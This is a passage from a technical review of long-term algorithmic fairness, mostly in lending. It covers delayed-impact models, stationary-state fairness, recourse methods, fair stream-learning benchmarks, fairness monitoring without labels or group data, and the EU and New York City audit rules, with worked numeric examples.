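A borrower who repays a loan usually gets a higher credit score, and one who defaults gets a lower one. The lender uses the score to judge the next application, so its decisions today partly determine who will qualify later. This feedback loop can turn a rule meant to protect a group into one that harms it, as *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed for lending.

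Some feedback loops change the records more than the people. Police find more crime where they patrol more, so a model trained on recorded crime will send them back to the same districts, even if crime is equally common elsewhere.

### How equal approval rates can lower a group's scores

Let $p_g(x)$ be the share of group $g$ with score $x$, $a_g(x)$ the share of those people whom the lender approves, and $\rho(x)$ their chance of repaying. If a repayment raises a score by $c_+$ and a default lowers it by $c_-$, the group's average score changes by

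$$\Delta\mu_g=\sum_x p_g(x)\,a_g(x)\,\bigl[\rho(x)\,c_+-(1-\rho(x))\,c_-\bigr]$$

In this model, a rejection leaves the score unchanged.

Suppose 900 people in group A and 100 in group B apply. A repayment adds 75 points and a default subtracts 150. The lender earns one unit from each repaid loan and loses four on each default.

| Score | Chance of repaying | Share of group A | Share of group B | Expected score change from a loan | Expected profit |
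|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 90% | 60% | 10% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 650 | 75% | 30% | 20% | +18.75 | −0.25 |
| 550 | 40% | 10% | 70% | −60 | −2 |

A lender that only wants profit approves everyone with a score of 750 and nobody else. If it must approve both groups at the same rate, it profits most by continuing to approve 60% of group A and raising group B's approval rate to 60%. Half of the loans in group B then go to people with a score of 550, most of whom default.

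| Rule | Group A approved | Group B approved | Change in group B's average score | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 60% | 10% | +5.25 | 275 |
| Equal approval rates | 60% | 60% | −9 | 210 |
| Equal opportunity | 60% | 57% | −7.3 | 216 |
| Highest average score for group B | 60% | 30% | +9 | 270 |

Liu and colleagues prove that equal approval rates lower a group's average score if the group makes up a small enough share of applicants and its average would fall at the approval rate the lender prefers for the other group. The group's share matters because a lender won't give up many profitable loans in a large group to avoid a few bad ones in a small group. If group B made up 30% of applicants in the example, the lender would instead approve 30% of each group. Group B's average would rise by 9 points, but half of group A's borrowers would lose their loans.

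Maximizing profit does no such harm in the example because the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than the borrower needs to expect a higher score. The lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment, while a default lowers the borrower's score by twice as much as a repayment raises it. Every loan that is profitable on average therefore also raises the borrower's expected score. Liu and colleagues assume throughout that profitable loans have this effect. Without that assumption, maximizing profit could lower scores too.

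The results also depend on whether the lender estimates repayment correctly. If the lender underestimates group B's repayment rate, and people with a score of 550 actually repay 60% of the time, equal approval rates raise the group's average score by 4.5 points. Liu and colleagues show more generally that underestimating a group's repayment rate narrows the range of cases in which fairness rules harm the group.

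They suggest that a lender could instead maximize the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, this costs five units, compared with 65 for equal approval rates. It is the better policy if the score is what matters, but people's welfare depends on more than their scores. Equal approval rates give loans to 30 extra people, and the 12 who repay would probably object to losing their loans to raise their group's average.

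### When the fairer rule also pays

The same feedback can make fairness cost a lender less than it first appears to. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending rules on the population that each rule creates. In the example, a loan to someone with a score of 650 loses the lender 0.25 on average, but three in four of these borrowers repay and reach 725. If people with a score of 725 repay 86% of the time, lending to each of them in the next round earns the lender 0.30 on average. That is 0.225 per original loan, which offsets most of the initial loss. If the lender had rejected these applicants at 650, they would still be unprofitable.

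Valdrighi and colleagues simulated this with US credit scores for Black and white consumers. The fairness goal was to reduce the rejection rate of whichever group the lender rejected most often. The most profitable cut-off for Black applicants was initially about 655. Lowering it to about 620, 580 or 550, depending on whether a repayment added 37.5, 75 or 150 points to the borrower's score, reduced both later rejections and the lender's later losses. Demographic parity left the lender worse off because it also raised the cut-off for white applicants, who were 88% of the population, and the lost business outweighed the gain.

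These comparisons count the lender's losses only after the scores have changed. In the example, the first round costs 0.25 per loan and the second earns back 0.225, so the lender still has a small net loss after two rounds. A lender would want to know how many rounds it takes to break even, but the one-step model can't show this.

Another of their simulations shows that a lender's accuracy can improve even when its loans harm borrowers. Scores could only fall, by 150 points after a default. When the lender gave more weight to fairness, it approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their chances of repaying later fell. The lender's later accuracy improved because it could now correctly reject people whom its loans had harmed.

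### Equality at a date or in the long run

People mean several things by long-term fairness. One is that the groups should be in the same position at some future date. *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models* (Hu, Wu and Zhang, 2024) measures this by the Wasserstein distance between the groups' features at step $T$. For scores, this distance is the average number of points by which people in one group would have to move to match the other group's distribution. In the table of scores above, it is 110 points.

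When the groups' feature distributions are close, any model that ignores group membership and responds smoothly to the features will have a small demographic parity gap. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching equality may require treating the groups differently along the way, and that changing the decisions may not be enough.

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, ask for a fair position that also lasts. Let $\mu^s_t(x)$ be the share of group $s$ with score $x$ in round $t$. The lender's policy $\pi(d\mid x,s)$ gives the probability of decision $d$, $\ell(y\mid x,s)$ is the probability of outcome $y$, and $g(k\mid x,d,y,s)$ is the probability that the score then becomes $k$. Someone with score $x$ moves to score $k$ with probability

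$$P^s_\pi(x,k)=\sum_{d,y} g(k\mid x,d,y,s)\,\pi(d\mid x,s)\,\ell(y\mid x,s)$$

and the group's scores in the next round are

$$\mu^s_{t+1}(k)=\sum_x \mu^s_t(x)\,P^s_\pi(x,k)$$

A distribution is stationary if another round leaves it unchanged, so that $\mu^s=\mu^sP^s_\pi$. The lender looks for a policy whose stationary distributions meet a fairness target, such as equal scores in both groups. If people can eventually move from any score to any other and the process does not run in a fixed cycle, a group's score distribution approaches the same stationary distribution from any starting point.

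Suppose scores are either high or low, and the lender approves everyone with a high score. One in ten of these borrowers defaults and drops to a low score. The lender also approves a share $a$ of people with low scores. A share $q$ of those borrowers repay and move up, and everyone else with a low score stays there. In the stationary state, as many people move up as down, so the share of the group with high scores is

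$$h=\frac{aq}{aq+0.1}$$

Let $q$ be 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. If the lender approves half of the low scorers in both groups, 75% of group A and 67% of group B end up with high scores. To bring group B to 75% as well, the lender must approve 75% of its low scorers. It then approves 93.75% of group B overall but 87.5% of group A, so equalizing the share of high scorers creates a lasting demographic parity gap of about 6 points.

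Equality between groups alone is also too weak a target. A lender that never approved low scorers would eventually make the two groups equal, because everyone would default sooner or later and then never get another loan.

The stationary state may take many years to reach. If 20% of group B has high scores at the start, the share reaches 71% after five rounds. With three-year loans, five rounds take 15 years, and the calculation assumes repayment behaviour stays the same throughout. Rateike and colleagues suggest subsidies to help people in the meantime. A one-off subsidy that lifts some people to a high score makes the groups converge sooner but does not change the stationary state. To change that state, a policymaker would have to alter the process itself, for example by helping low scorers repay in every round.

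### Equal benefits and causal paths

A group can reach equality after receiving fewer benefits than another group along the way. Return parity, a definition described by Gohar and colleagues, therefore requires the groups' expected total benefits to be nearly equal, usually giving later benefits less weight. The table continues the example, assuming that group A starts at its stationary state and each loan counts as one benefit.

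| Round | Group B with high scores | Group B approved | Group A approved | Total loans per 100 people so far, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80.0% | 87.5% | −7.5 |
| 2 | 42% | 85.5% | 87.5% | −9.5 |
| 3 | 55% | 88.8% | 87.5% | −8.2 |
| 6 | 71% | 92.7% | 87.5% | +4.7 |

Without discounting, the totals are almost equal after five rounds, and group B then moves ahead. The policy would therefore pass a test of equal accumulated benefit only around the fifth round. Counting every loan as a benefit also makes the lender's policy look better than it is, since some loans end in default.

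Another approach asks why the groups differ. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, draw a causal graph in which arrows run from group membership to people's features, from features to decisions, and from decisions to later features. They define long-term fairness at step $T$ by a difference that one can write as

$$\Pr\bigl[\hat Y_T=1 \mid \text{do}_L(G=a)\bigr]-\Pr\bigl[\hat Y_T=1 \mid \text{do}_L(G=b)\bigr]$$

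Here $L$ is a chosen set of paths through the graph, and $\text{do}_L(G=a)$ means switching people's group to $a$ while letting the switch act only along those paths. The formula compares the approval rates that the lender's model would produce after each switch. The paths run through earlier features and decisions but leave out features that the lender may legitimately use and that its decisions do not affect.

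If people in group B in the example had group A's starting scores but were otherwise still treated as members of group B, their approval rate would rise by about 14 percentage points in round one but only 1 point in round six, so the effect of the unequal start fades. Hu and Zhang measure short-term fairness separately, as the direct effect of group membership on each decision. That effect doesn't fade here, because in every round the lender approves 75% of low scorers in group B and 50% in group A. They recommend limiting both effects, and accept that the two limits can conflict.

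### Does fairness at every step last?

Recourse means giving rejected people a realistic way to qualify, such as training or advice on reducing debt. Gohar and colleagues describe equal improvability, which requires that rejected people in each group be equally likely to qualify with a limited effort. In the first lending example, suppose the cut-off is 700 and a limited effort adds 50 points. Then 75% of the rejected people in group A could qualify, but only 22% of those in group B.

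*Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness* (Gumucio and Zhang, 2026) extends recourse over several rounds. Its method, SCARF, plans a series of changes to each person's features, within a total budget, without changing the decision model. Gumucio and Zhang compared SCARF with other methods on fully simulated data and on Taiwanese credit records that they extended with simulated later rounds.

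In the fully simulated data, a model held to demographic parity kept the groups' approval rates close in each round, but the groups' features quickly moved apart. With SCARF, the approval gap was slightly larger at first, but the difference in features shrank over time. SCARF's accuracy averaged 0.86 over ten rounds, and a method based on equal improvability averaged 0.84. This difference is small given how much the second method's accuracy varied between runs.

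This is some evidence that fairness at every step isn't enough, but the comparison favoured SCARF. The simulation includes a separate drift for each group, which can push the groups apart whatever the lender decides. SCARF had a budget to counteract the drift, while the demographic parity model could only approve or reject people. A fairer test would have given people the same help under either model.

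Gumucio and Zhang also prove that spreading help over time is at least as good as saving it all for the last round. The proof assumes that nobody's features change without help, which is false in their simulations whenever there is drift. In practice, the lender may also change its model before someone finishes a recourse plan, and earlier work that Gumucio and Zhang cite found that the plan can then fail.

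### What FairSense found

FairSense, the tool by She and colleagues whose scoring formulas appeared earlier, varies the assumptions. A developer specifies possible system designs and ways people might respond. FairSense simulates every combination, then fits a regression to find which choices affect fairness most.

| System | Combinations | Most influential choice | Share of variation explained |
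|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | Whether the lender maximizes profit or enforces equal opportunity | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | The type of prediction model | 97% |
| Predictive policing | 105 | How much crime police discover outside predicted hotspots | 69% |

In the policing simulations, a measure of unequal police attention between districts rose on average from 0.7% to 21.5%. Discovering more crime outside the hotspots reduced the disparity, presumably because the model then learns from a less distorted record. In the opioid simulations, the gap between women's and men's average risk scores grew from 0.3% to 2.9%, and grew more with boosted decision trees than with a neural network.

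In the most surprising result, She and colleagues conclude that a profit-maximizing lender is fairer in the long term than one that enforces equal opportunity. However, their regression used the maximum increase in the demographic parity gap, which leaves out the initial gap. If the gap of the profit-maximizing lender in the first example stayed at 50 points, that lender would score better than one whose gap rose from 0 to 5 points. The result therefore shows which lender's gap grew less, and that lender may still have the larger gap.

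The percentages also depend on the ranges the developer tries. If the developer varies a choice only a little, it will seem unimportant, however much it matters.

### How much depends on the assumed response?

The strength of these results depends on the rule for how people respond, and researchers have rarely checked that rule against data. In the first example, 36 of the 60 borrowers in group B repay under equal approval rates and 24 default. The group's average score changes by

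$$0.36\,c_+-0.24\,c_-$$

so it falls only if a default costs more than 1.5 times what a repayment gains. If a default cost 75 points instead of 150, the average would rise by 9 points instead of falling by 9, and equal approval rates would help group B more than profit-seeking would. The lending simulations in FairSense used gains of 8 to 20 points and losses of 16 to 40, so the ratio ranged from 0.8 to 5. Both conclusions fall within that range. The monitor described earlier that tracks changing credit scores has a similar weakness, because someone must tell it the size of each change.

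Liu and colleagues reply that nobody can predict the effect of a fairness rule without some model of outcomes. People who expect equal approval rates to help a group also assume something about how loans affect borrowers, usually without stating it. This is a good argument for modelling, but it doesn't show that any particular model is right. Liu and colleagues accept that regulation based on their approach would be only as good as the model behind it. They also limit their analysis to one step, partly because economic conditions may matter more than lending decisions over longer periods.

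She and colleagues argue that a simulation can be useful without being accurate, because its purpose is to find out which uncertainties matter. They consider it ethically questionable to deploy many versions of a system just to check the simulations, and they cite agreement with earlier studies as partial support. This support is weak for lending, because the earlier study, by Liu and colleagues, used the same credit data and a similar rule for score changes. They also suggest comparing the assumed changes with what happens after deployment, which is more useful because a lender could do this with its own borrowers.

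Rateike and colleagues propose using historical data to learn how people respond to decisions. The data could come from another lender whose applicants respond to loans in the same way. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) starts with a measure of how an existing model later affected each person, then places fairness limits on a new model's impact. But suitable records are scarce. Gumucio and Zhang used simulated data because standard fairness data sets, including those from the American Community Survey, do not follow the same people over time.

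Even with good records, the drop in a borrower's score after a default can exaggerate the harm done by lending. If the borrower defaulted after losing their job, their score might have fallen without the loan. A lender's own records also lack loan outcomes for people it never approves. The profit-maximizing lender in the first example has made no loans at scores of 550 or 650, but it would need to know the effects of those loans before adopting a fairer rule. It could learn from another lender or approve some of these people as a trial, but six in ten of those with a score of 550 would default.

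## How far do the published results carry over to real use?

Most tests of fair stream learning replay a fixed data set as if it were a stream. They also assume that true outcomes arrive immediately, that each person's group is known, and that only one protected attribute matters. A lender can rarely rely on any of these assumptions.

### Shuffled data sets have no drift

Iosifidis and colleagues put six of FABBOO's nine data sets in random order and averaged the results over ten shuffles. Shuffling gives each case the same chance of appearing at any point, so the mix of cases can't change systematically along the stream. Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026), in *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, recommend shuffling for the opposite purpose, which is to remove any existing drift from each batch of data when building test streams with known changes.

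The lender in an earlier example switched models in July, so it favoured one group by 20 percentage points in the first half of the year and the other group by the same amount in the second half. If a researcher shuffled the order of its decisions, both groups would have approval rates of about 50% in every long stretch.

Tests on shuffled data can show whether a method learns in a single pass with limited memory, but they reveal little about how it handles change. CFSMOTE, for example, has three drift detectors, but Lammers and colleagues tested it on Adult and the KDD census records in random order, so there was no real drift to detect. They said they knew of no drifting data set with both rare outcomes and a large enough disparity.

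Two of the real data sets in the FABBOO tests, police records and 21,443 loans, were in time order. Plain boosting identified so few felonies in the police records that its gap was already below one point, so the loans were the only real sequence with a sizeable gap to close. FABBOO removed about 95% of plain boosting's average demographic parity gap on the six shuffled data sets, but only 43% on the loans. For equal opportunity, the figures were 90% and 71%. One data set isn't enough to establish that drift caused the difference, and because the loans have only one true order, there are no repeated runs to show how much of it was due to chance.

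Some researchers instead sort the data to imitate drift. *FARF* (2021), which presents a fair forest of decision trees for streams, orders the Adult and census records by race. This creates change over time, but few lenders would see all applicants of one race before any of the next.

When a paper tests methods on only a few data sets, the choice of data sets can also determine which method performs best. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) compares two drift detectors, DDM and CUSUM, on different sets of three real streams. DDM performs better on one set, CUSUM on another, and they perform about equally on a third.

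Drift can affect models differently on artificial streams than on streams derived from real data. Hinder and colleagues trained five kinds of model on 400 cases each and tested them on data with and without drift. On standard artificial streams, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes did far more harm than a change in the inputs alone. On streams derived from real data, both changes did much less harm, and the change in inputs was usually slightly worse. Adding 200 cases from a drifted distribution to the training data usually hurt performance on the artificial streams when the relation had changed, but it tended to help on real data whose labels had not been artificially changed.

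These results concern accuracy, not fairness, but they matter for any fair learner that discards old cases after an alarm. FABBOO's smallest window gave the smallest gaps under simulated drift, but that advantage may not carry over to real applicants.

Developers also tend to choose settings on the same streams they report results on. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* recommends choosing them on all data sets except the one used for the test. This is closer to the position of a lender, which must choose settings before its own applicants arrive. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) still describes the evaluation of drift detectors as poorly standardized, so researchers in fair stream learning have no settled practice to adopt.

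### Building a stream from causes

In *Realistic Benchmarks for Fair Stream Learning*, Lammers and colleagues extract causal relations from fixed fairness data sets and use them to generate drifting streams. In a lending example, education might affect occupation, which might affect income, which might affect repayment. A program would create each applicant by drawing these features in order. Weakening the link between education and occupation for group B halfway through the stream would change that group's incomes and repayment rates, and the researcher would know when the drift happened and what caused it.

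The method also lets users set how rare an outcome is and introduce different kinds of bias. It is clearly better than shuffling or sorting, but someone still has to invent the changes. Researchers can therefore use such a stream to test whether a learner handles a given shift, but not to estimate how often that shift happens in practice.

Lammers and colleagues also object that researchers mostly evaluate fair learners on the gap they were designed to reduce. Their separate tests of CFSMOTE show why this matters. The table gives results on the KDD census records, in percent or percentage points. Disparate impact is 1 minus the ratio of women's rate of favourable predictions to men's.

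| | Demographic parity gap | Disparate impact | Equal opportunity gap | Predictive equality gap | Predictions that change with recorded sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFSMOTE | 9.1 | 40.4 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| FABBOO, aiming at equal opportunity | 5.8 | 39.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| FABBOO, aiming at demographic parity | 0.1 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 4.6 | 11.3 |
| FAHT | 2.4 | 73.5 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

FAHT predicted a high income for hardly anyone, as in earlier tests. This kept its demographic parity gap to 2.4 points, even though women received favourable predictions at only about a quarter of the rate men did.

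The version of FABBOO that aims at demographic parity has another problem, which a table of absolute gaps doesn't show. On Adult, Iosifidis and colleagues found an equal opportunity gap of 18 points for this version and 19 points for plain boosting, but the two gaps run in opposite directions. Plain boosting favoured men, whereas the reported accuracy and error rates imply that FABBOO identified about 71% of high-earning men and 89% of high-earning women.

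### What one combined score hides

Wang and colleagues proposed Fairness Bonded Utility (FBU) to make such comparisons easier. It starts with an ordinary model and replaces 10% of its decisions with one fixed answer, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. At that point everyone gets the same answer, so there is no gap between groups. The steps show how much performance a developer would lose by reducing the gap without any fairness method.

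Suppose a lender's model has 80% accuracy and a 20-point gap, and 60% of applicants would default. If the lender replaced a random half of the model's decisions with rejections, the gap would halve to 10 points and accuracy would fall to 70%. A fairness method that achieves a 10-point gap with 74% accuracy therefore beats this baseline.

Under FBU, a result is "win-win" if both fairness and performance improve, and "good" if one of them gets worse but the trade-off beats the baseline. A result is "poor" if the trade-off is below the baseline, "inverted" if performance improves but fairness gets worse, and "lose-lose" if both get worse. The output is the percentage of results in each category, pooled over runs and all pairings of a performance measure with a fairness measure. Wang and colleagues' own method, FS2, had good or win-win results 79% of the time, compared with 58% for FABBOO and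 32% for FAHT.

The pooling is a serious weakness because very different methods can get the same score. A method that removed the demographic parity gap with little loss of predictive performance but doubled the equal opportunity gap could score 50%. So could a method that modestly reduced both gaps on half of the data sets and failed on the rest. A lender that cares about equal opportunity should reject the first method. The score also doesn't show whether a gap closed because group B got more loans or because group A got fewer.

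Another problem is that some figures behind the comparison nearly match figures published earlier for different datasets. For OSBoost, the plain boosting method in the FABBOO tests, Wang and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.73 and gaps between age groups of 0.18 and 0.19 on bank marketing records. Iosifidis and colleagues had reported 0.74, 0.18 and 0.19 on Adult, comparing women and men. On a set of credit records, Wang and colleagues report 0.65, 0.04 and 0.06, while the earlier figures for bank marketing were 0.65, 0.03 and 0.06. The figures for C-SMOTE show the same pattern. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone should rerun the comparison before anyone relies on the 79%.

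### Outcomes that take years to arrive

Wang and colleagues assume that each true outcome arrives before the next case. Cano and colleagues point out that the usual lending example also assumes that the lender learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online* (2019), which presents an algorithm for approximately equalized odds, leaves late loan outcomes to future work.

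With three-year loans, the lender can measure different things at different times:

| Time | What the lender can compute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the decision | Demographic parity gap and differences in scores | Whether the scores match repayment |
| During the loan | Late payments and early defaults | Most repayments |
| After three years | Default rates among borrowers | Outcomes for rejected applicants, and so the true equal opportunity and predictive equality gaps |

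The middle stage is easy to misread because borrowers can default early but usually finish repaying only at the end of the loan. Suppose 10% of borrowers in each group eventually default, but a quarter of group A's defaults and half of group B's happen in the first year. After a year, the default rates are 2.5% and 5%, so group B looks twice as risky. Training only on closed loans would be even worse, because nearly all loans closed by then would be defaults.

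*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests granting loans to a randomly selected group of applicants and monitoring fairness among them. The lender records what its model would have decided, so it can later estimate the true equal opportunity gap.

The cost can be high. Suppose the lender in the table of 200 decisions approves 500 random applicants from each group. About 300 in group A and 200 in group B would repay, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 8 points around the 10-point gap. But the model would have rejected 520 of these 1,000 applicants, and 400 of those 520 would default. The lender would also have to wait three years for the result, which would then describe people who applied three years earlier. It could run its current model on their old applications, but that would not show how the model treats today's applicants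 if they differ from the earlier ones.

Monitoring applications alone is easier but can miss important changes. Motta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, note that many drift detectors are impractical because they need true outcomes. In their simulated lending example, age and income start out unrelated and then become negatively correlated. The distribution of incomes does not change, and the standard deviation of ages grows only from 10 to about 11.5 years, so a detector that monitored each feature separately might detect very little change.

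The rule for who should get a loan also changes in the simulation, so that older people qualify less often. When Motta and colleagues retrained the model for accuracy, the weight on age went from almost zero to −3.5, compared with 8.4 for income, so being older now directly lowers an applicant's score.

### When nobody knows who is in which group

Even the demographic parity gap requires knowing each applicant's group. Lenders that can't ask for it sometimes guess from surnames and addresses. Let $q_a$ be the share of people labelled A who really belong to group A, and let $q_b$ be the same for group B. If the errors are unrelated to approval within each group, then

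$$\text{measured gap}=(q_a+q_b-1)\times\text{true gap}$$

With both shares at 80%, a true gap of 16 points is measured as 9.6 points. If neighbourhoods became more mixed and both shares fell to 70%, the measured gap would drop to 6.4 points even though the lender treated everyone as before. A falling measured gap may therefore mean only that the guesses have got worse.

Guessing people's group can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose 80% of group A live in district 1 and 20% in district 2, and the reverse is true for group B. The lender approves 60% of applicants from district 1 and 40% from district 2, regardless of group. The true approval rates are 56% for group A and 44% for group B, a gap of 12 points, but an auditor who guesses group from district finds a gap of 20. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026), a study of credit default models, stresses that proxies need validation on new data.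 The lender would have to repeat that validation as people move.

Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, address missing outcomes, not missing group data. FairCanary ranks people by score within each group, divides each ranking into equal bins and compares the averages:

$$\text{QDD}_k=\bar s_{a,k}-\bar s_{b,k}$$

Here $\bar s_{g,k}$ is the average score in bin $k$ of group $g$, and QDD stands for quantile demographic disparity. Comparing the groups bin by bin can show differences that cancel out in the overall average. In the earlier example of two groups with the same average score but approval rates of 90% and 10%, the difference would be −0.8 in the lowest of ten bins, +0.2 in each of the middle eight and −0.8 in the highest.

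Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson tested FairCanary on a simulated salary model with 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day, a data error recorded all women with postgraduate degrees as ordinary graduates. The difference between women's and men's average predictions fell from +$156 to −$8,677, and the system correctly traced the drop to education. The test is a useful demonstration of monitoring, but it used only one bin, so it compared overall averages, not quantiles. The reported drop is also about twice what the stated set-up implies. If one in five women had a postgraduate degree and each lost $20,000, the average would fall by about $4,000.

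The comparison was somewhat unfair to ordinary measures because the alarm limit was set at 20 points. Demographic parity triggered no alarm at any of three salary cut-offs, but the gap at the $100,000 cut-off was 8.3 points, so a 5-point limit would have detected the error.

Because QDD does not use outcomes, it cannot show whether a difference in scores reflects a difference in repayment or a mistake by the model. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson therefore recommend using it alongside measures that need outcomes.

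Another approach needs group data but no outcomes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test of whether a person's group can be predicted from how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction. This can expose a model that favours a group through one feature and penalizes it through another, so that the effects cancel in the approval rates. However, the group might also be predictable because incomes differ between the groups and the model uses income. An auditor would still have to decide whether that use is legitimate.

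### More than one attribute

FABBOO assumes a single protected group that never changes, and it adjusts the threshold only for that group. If drift put the other group at a disadvantage, FABBOO could not lower the threshold for that group. Iosifidis and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to allow adjustments in both directions.

Checking sex and race separately can also miss discrimination against people with a particular combination of the two. Suppose four equally large subgroups apply, and the lender approves 80% of men in racial group A, 20% of women in group A, 20% of men in group B and 80% of women in group B. Men and women both have a 50% approval rate, as do groups A and B, but within each racial group the rates for men and women differ by 60 percentage points.

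*Towards Fairness-aware Online Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Streams* (Sadeghi, 2023) presents MQ-OFL, a method developed for this problem. It keeps queues of cases and adjusts the training data as new cases arrive, based on how rare each outcome is and how the model has treated people so far. It also considers several attributes at once. The test data include Adult and COMPAS, so the shortage of real streams affects this work too.

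Checking several attributes at once also makes chance a bigger problem. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups. With 10,000 applicants spread evenly, each subgroup has 250. Even if the lender approved everyone with the same probability of one half, the highest and lowest subgroup approval rates would differ by about 14 percentage points on average. Testing each subgroup with a 5% false-positive rate would produce about two false alarms per audit, or 24 a year with monthly audits.

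Ferrara proposes tests that adapt to the size of each subgroup. Large subgroups get a standard test that compares the disparity with its sampling error, and small ones get a Bayesian estimate. The method also calculates the smallest disparity that an audit could detect for a given subgroup size. For a rare combination of attributes, auditors may have to report that they don't have enough data to tell whether there is a disparity.

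### What the law requires, and how often

The European Union's AI Act classifies credit scoring and recruitment systems as high-risk. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on such a system's performance throughout its lifetime, but it does not specify how often they must do so or which fairness measure to use. Article 15 directly addresses the feedback loop in lending by requiring developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

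The rules on reassessment are looser. Under Article 43, changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment do not count as a substantial modification. A lender that described its monthly retraining in advance, including the expected effects on performance, might therefore retrain for years without a new assessment.

The Act as adopted in 2024 also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Deleting the data makes repeated measurement harder, though a lender could keep monthly totals for each group without the individual records.

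None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is more specific but covers only hiring and promotion. An employer may not use an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor groups people by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For the lender in the table of 200 decisions, this ratio would be 40/56 = 0.71. The calculation doesn't use later outcomes, so late labels don't affect it, but it doesn't show whether the tool rejects qualified people more often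 in one group. The law sets no minimum ratio, and auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

A yearly check would be frequent enough to track some of the changes described earlier. In Chicago's southern suburbs, the disparity in property assessments shrank by nearly a fifth over about three years while the assessments stayed the same, and the gaps in the surgical models changed over a decade. But a reassessment in 2021 removed much of the disparity within Chicago at once. If a retrained hiring tool changed as abruptly just after its audit, the published figures could be wrong for almost a year.

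Pooling a year of data can also hide a short failure. If the error in the FairCanary simulation lasted one day and every other day had the usual difference of +$156, the yearly average would still be about +$132.

More frequent audits help only if each one covers enough people. An employer that assesses 1,200 candidates a year, half from each group, has about 50 from each group per month. In the earlier example, groups of that size differed by an average of 8 points through chance alone. Such an employer would learn more by comparing the old and new versions of the tool whenever it changes.
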